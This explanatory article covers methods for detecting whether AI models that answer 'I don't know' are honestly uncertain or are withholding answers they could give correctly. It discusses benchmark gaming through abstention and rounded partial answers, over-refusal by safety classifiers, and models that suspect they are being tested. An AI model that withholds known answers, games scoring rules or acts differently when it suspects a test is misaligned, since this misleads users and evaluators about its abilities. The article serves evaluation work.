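"I don't know" is honest if the model's answer would probably have been wrong, and evasive if it would probably have been right. The reply looks the same in both cases, so testers have to find out what the model would have answered if it hadn't declined. Most public scores for released models record only how often a model was right, was wrong or declined to answer, which isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

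### Two models with identical scores

Suppose two models take a test of 100 short questions. Each gets 40 right and 10 wrong and replies "I don't know" to the other 50. They have the same accuracy, coverage and hallucination rate. But one is honestly uncertain and would have had a 10% chance of being right on each question it declined, while the other is withholding answers and would have had a 70% chance.

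| Result | Honest model | Withholding model |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 40 / 10 / 50 | 40 / 10 / 50 |
| Declined questions it gets right if forced to answer | 5 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Accuracy if it answers all 100 | 45% | 75% |
| Points gained by answering the declined questions, penalty of 1 | −40 | +20 |
| Points gained by answering the declined questions, penalty of 4 | −175 | −25 |

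At a penalty of 1, the withholding model gives up 20 points by not answering. At a penalty of 4, not answering would be sensible, because a 70% chance of being right is below the answering threshold of 80%. Testers can therefore find out what a model knows by forcing it to answer, but they also need a threshold to decide whether it should have answered.

### Five tests and their weaknesses

The most direct test is to ask the declined questions again without letting the model abstain, either by demanding a best guess or by writing the start of its reply. Che and colleagues used a forced answer to show that their collapsed model could still correctly answer what it had refused. A single correct answer can be luck, especially on multiple-choice questions, so testers should sample several answers to each question and compare the share that are right with chance. The test can also underestimate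 knowledge if a model trained to refuse keeps refusing, or gives worse answers than it could when forced.

When a long answer leaves out a fact, such as the date of birth in a biography, testers can ask the model for it separately. A correct reply shows that the model could have supplied the date but doesn't show that the penalty caused the omission, since the model may have left it out to be brief.

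Counting supported claims before and after training shows how much correct detail a model's answers have lost. Wang and colleagues used this method to show that models with better claim accuracy gave readers fewer facts. A lower count isn't always a loss, because the model may have dropped trivia. The count can also stay the same when the model replaces relevant facts with padding. The method also requires the model from before the training, which outsiders usually can't get for commercial models.

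Testers can also plot accuracy against coverage. They rank a model's answers by confidence, then calculate the share that are right among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on. Both models in the example are 80% right at 50% coverage. At full coverage, the honest model falls to 45% and the withholding model only to 75%. An ordinary test gives only the point at 50%, where the two models match. Plotting the rest of the curve requires answers to the questions they declined. Accuracy at full coverage is more informative than the curve's slope, because a model whose confidence is meaningless also has a flat curve.

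The proposal by Kalai and colleagues to print the penalty next to each question can also serve as a test. Testers ask the same questions with penalties of 1, 3 and 9, which set thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. If the withholding model judged its chances perfectly and followed the rule, it would answer 100, 50 and 0 questions. The honest model would answer 50, 50 and 0. A model that declines the same 50 questions at penalties of 1 and 3 is not adjusting to the penalty. But a model might respond to a harsher penalty by abstaining more often at random, so testers should check that it drops the questions it is least likely to get right.

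Comparing a model's helpfulness with that of the starting model detects withholding that makes answers less useful. FACTS Grounding similarly rejects true answers that don't address the request. But a judge that can't verify facts may prefer a confident falsehood to an honest "I don't know". The honest model could then lose on the 45 declined questions it would have got wrong, so the helpfulness comparison works only alongside a check for truth.

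Anyone who can send prompts to a released model can force answers or print penalties, because neither test requires the starting model.

### An early comparison on SimpleQA

The usual historical example is OpenAI's comparison of two of its own models on SimpleQA, which Kalai and colleagues published in September 2025:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
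| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

With a penalty of 1 for each error, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51, although o4-mini is slightly more accurate. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, would have scored higher by refusing every question.

The comparison suggests that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained for good reason. The older model, o4-mini, answered an additional 51% of the questions, but had only 2 percentage points more right answers and 49 points more wrong ones. If the two models knew the same facts, about 4% of gpt-5-thinking-mini's abstentions replaced a right answer. But they are different models, so o4-mini's guesses can't show what gpt-5-thinking-mini would have said. Forcing gpt-5-thinking-mini to answer the questions it skipped would settle this.

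The two models also show that reasoning training doesn't by itself determine how often a model declines to answer. When OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, its reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined questions more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. OpenAI suggested that reasoning may help a model recognise what it doesn't know. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined almost no questions.

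### How AA-Omniscience scores silence

The company Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, runs a larger test with a built-in penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model then sorts the replies into right, partly right, wrong and not attempted. Two of the resulting measures are

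Omniscience Index = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The index uses the three-valued reward from earlier sections, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

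The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. The calculation excludes right answers, so a model can lower its rate by withholding them. The withholding model in the example has a rate of 10 ÷ 60, or 17%. If it answered all 100 questions, its rate would be 25 ÷ 25, or 100%, although its index would rise from 30 to 50. Any model that attempts every question and gives no partly right answers has a rate of 100% if it makes at least one mistake.

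This affects the company's overall ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, version 5.0 gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. With those weights, the withholding model would earn 8.2 points toward its overall score by withholding 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones, but only 7.5 by answering everything.

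A model can also avoid the penalty by giving a partly right answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. The reply "28.0" is wrong and loses a point, but "25" counts as partly right and isn't penalized. A model that is unsure of the decimal can therefore round its answer, which is a numerical version of the hedging described earlier.

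The November 2025 results show that the hallucination rate can mislead on its own. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 81%, so Jackson and colleagues place Haiku among the more reliable models. But Haiku got 16% of all questions right, while GPT-5 got 39%. Together with the hallucination rates, these figures imply that Haiku was wrong on about 22% of the questions and GPT-5 on 49%. Leaving aside partly right answers, GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions as Haiku and was right about as often when it did (44% against 42%). Haiku may still have been right to decline more questions, since it appears to know less.

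MiniCPM5-1B is an even clearer case. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed it as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Its name indicates about a billion parameters, very few for a current language model. A model that small is unlikely to store many specialist facts, so it probably got that rate by declining most questions.

### How the ranking changes with the penalty

Models that know more don't always abstain more reliably. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 57%. According to bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026), its hallucination rate was 86%, against 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the 43% of questions it didn't get right, or about 37% of all questions. Claude Fable 5 later led on both accuracy and the index, but ranked only 15th on the non-hallucination rate, as *Behold Mythos!* reports.

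In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the test, which drops questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. The best index at launch in 2025 was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. By the start of November 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon with a net score (the new name for the index) of 54. Removing easy questions can't explain a rise of that size, so models must have become better at answering, abstaining or both.

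The table compares three models. The hallucination rates of the two Gemini models, Fable's accuracy, and the net scores of Fable and Carbon are published figures. The other numbers are calculated from the formulas, and Argon's limits are inferred from the fact that it is not among the top three net scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
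| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48% | about 2% | at least 50% | at most 46 | 4% |

Fable has the best accuracy, Carbon the best net score and Argon the lowest hallucination rate. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, but Argon is the least likely by this test's definition.

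The appropriate ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable scores higher than Carbon only if the penalty is less than about 0.54 points. At a penalty of 9, Fable would score about −130 and Carbon 17, while Argon would beat Carbon if it got at least 40% of the questions right. These scores are recalculated from existing answers, so they don't show how the models would respond if told the penalty was 9. They might abstain more often, and Fable would have the most to gain.

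Carbon answered more questions than Argon, with at least 10 points more right answers but only 2 or 3 points more wrong ones. If both models were equally able to answer each question, Argon would have been declining questions it had about an 80% chance or better of getting right, which counts as withholding when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. But Carbon is newer and may be able to answer more questions correctly. The published scores are equally consistent with Argon withholding answers and with Argon lacking the information to answer.

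By the same comparison, Fable has about 9 points more right answers than Carbon and 17 points more wrong ones. If both models had the same factual knowledge, Fable's extra answers would be right only about 35% of the time, too rarely to be worth giving at a penalty of 1.

Abstention collapse can happen only if answering every question loses points on average. On this test, a model that gets 68% of the questions right no longer loses points by answering everything at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 4, it would still need to get more than 80% right to gain points on average.

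### What the developers report

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises the figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. On 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult factual questions, the model was right 60.1% of the time and unsure 12.9% of the time, which leaves 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 41% of the time.

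Google says that in its internal tests, Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon (Anews, *US tech giant Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 28 October 2026). On AA-Omniscience, however, Carbon has the higher hallucination rate, at 11% against Argon's 4%. Both results can be true because they measure different things. Google says Carbon states caveats instead of inventing missing evidence, whereas AA-Omniscience tests short answers from memory.

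Google also reports that Carbon reduced "overreach" by 26% and "under-service" by 29% in multi-step tasks. Overreach presumably means doing more than the user asked, and under-service doing less. Reporting both helps because a model that had only become more cautious would probably reduce overreach but increase under-service. These figures are about completing tasks, though, so they don't show whether Carbon withholds facts.

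The choice of comparison can make a new model look better. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews Google's documents and says that hallucinations are down, but that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. The choice of test material also affects which errors are found. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI measured GPT-5.5's hallucinations on real conversations that users had flagged. These conversations contain the kinds of errors people notice, but are less suited to detecting omissions, because users can't easily flag a fact they never saw.

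Some refusals have nothing to do with uncertainty. Fable's safety classifiers, separate programs that screen requests, block most biology research tasks and high-risk cybersecurity tasks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, so the drop may mean less over-refusal, but it isn't evidence that the model is better at judging what it knows.

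When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5.2, an older Claude model answers instead. Artificial Analysis also tested Fable 5.1 with a fallback, so Fable 5.1's score may include some answers from another model. A forced-answer test should exclude requests answered by a fallback model, or it could attribute one model's knowledge to another.

Tests may also fail to predict behaviour in ordinary use. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were being tested. Mowshowitz describes a similar increase for Argon. Anthropic says such suspicion makes it harder to predict how its models will behave in real use. Neither source shows that the suspicion affects abstention, but a model could plausibly be more careful when it suspects a test than in casual chat.

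### Why caution doesn't reveal the reward

AI companies rarely publish their reward functions. Mowshowitz's summary of Google's model card for Argon, for example, says only that Google used typical kinds of training methods. A model's caution is therefore not evidence that a hallucination penalty caused it. The model might have learned caution from human preference ratings, examples of good answers or a reward for calibrated confidence. The developer might also have asked for caution in the system prompt, and AA-Omniscience's own prompt encourages abstention.

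How much a model knows can also affect how easily it recognises when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in that language, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to estimate its confidence. The small model's perfect record of abstaining would then be due to the easier judgement rather than to how its developers had rewarded it.

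Published aims don't settle the question either. The Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, says that expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini's high abstention rate is consistent with that guidance, but the Spec doesn't say what score an abstention earned in training.

The developers of Baichuan-M3 published the formula for their model's hallucination penalty and compared versions trained with and without the factuality reward. The version trained with the reward made fewer false claims, which links a disclosed penalty to a finished model's behaviour. The developers did not force the model to supply what it had left out, so the comparison can't show how many true claims the penalty also suppressed.
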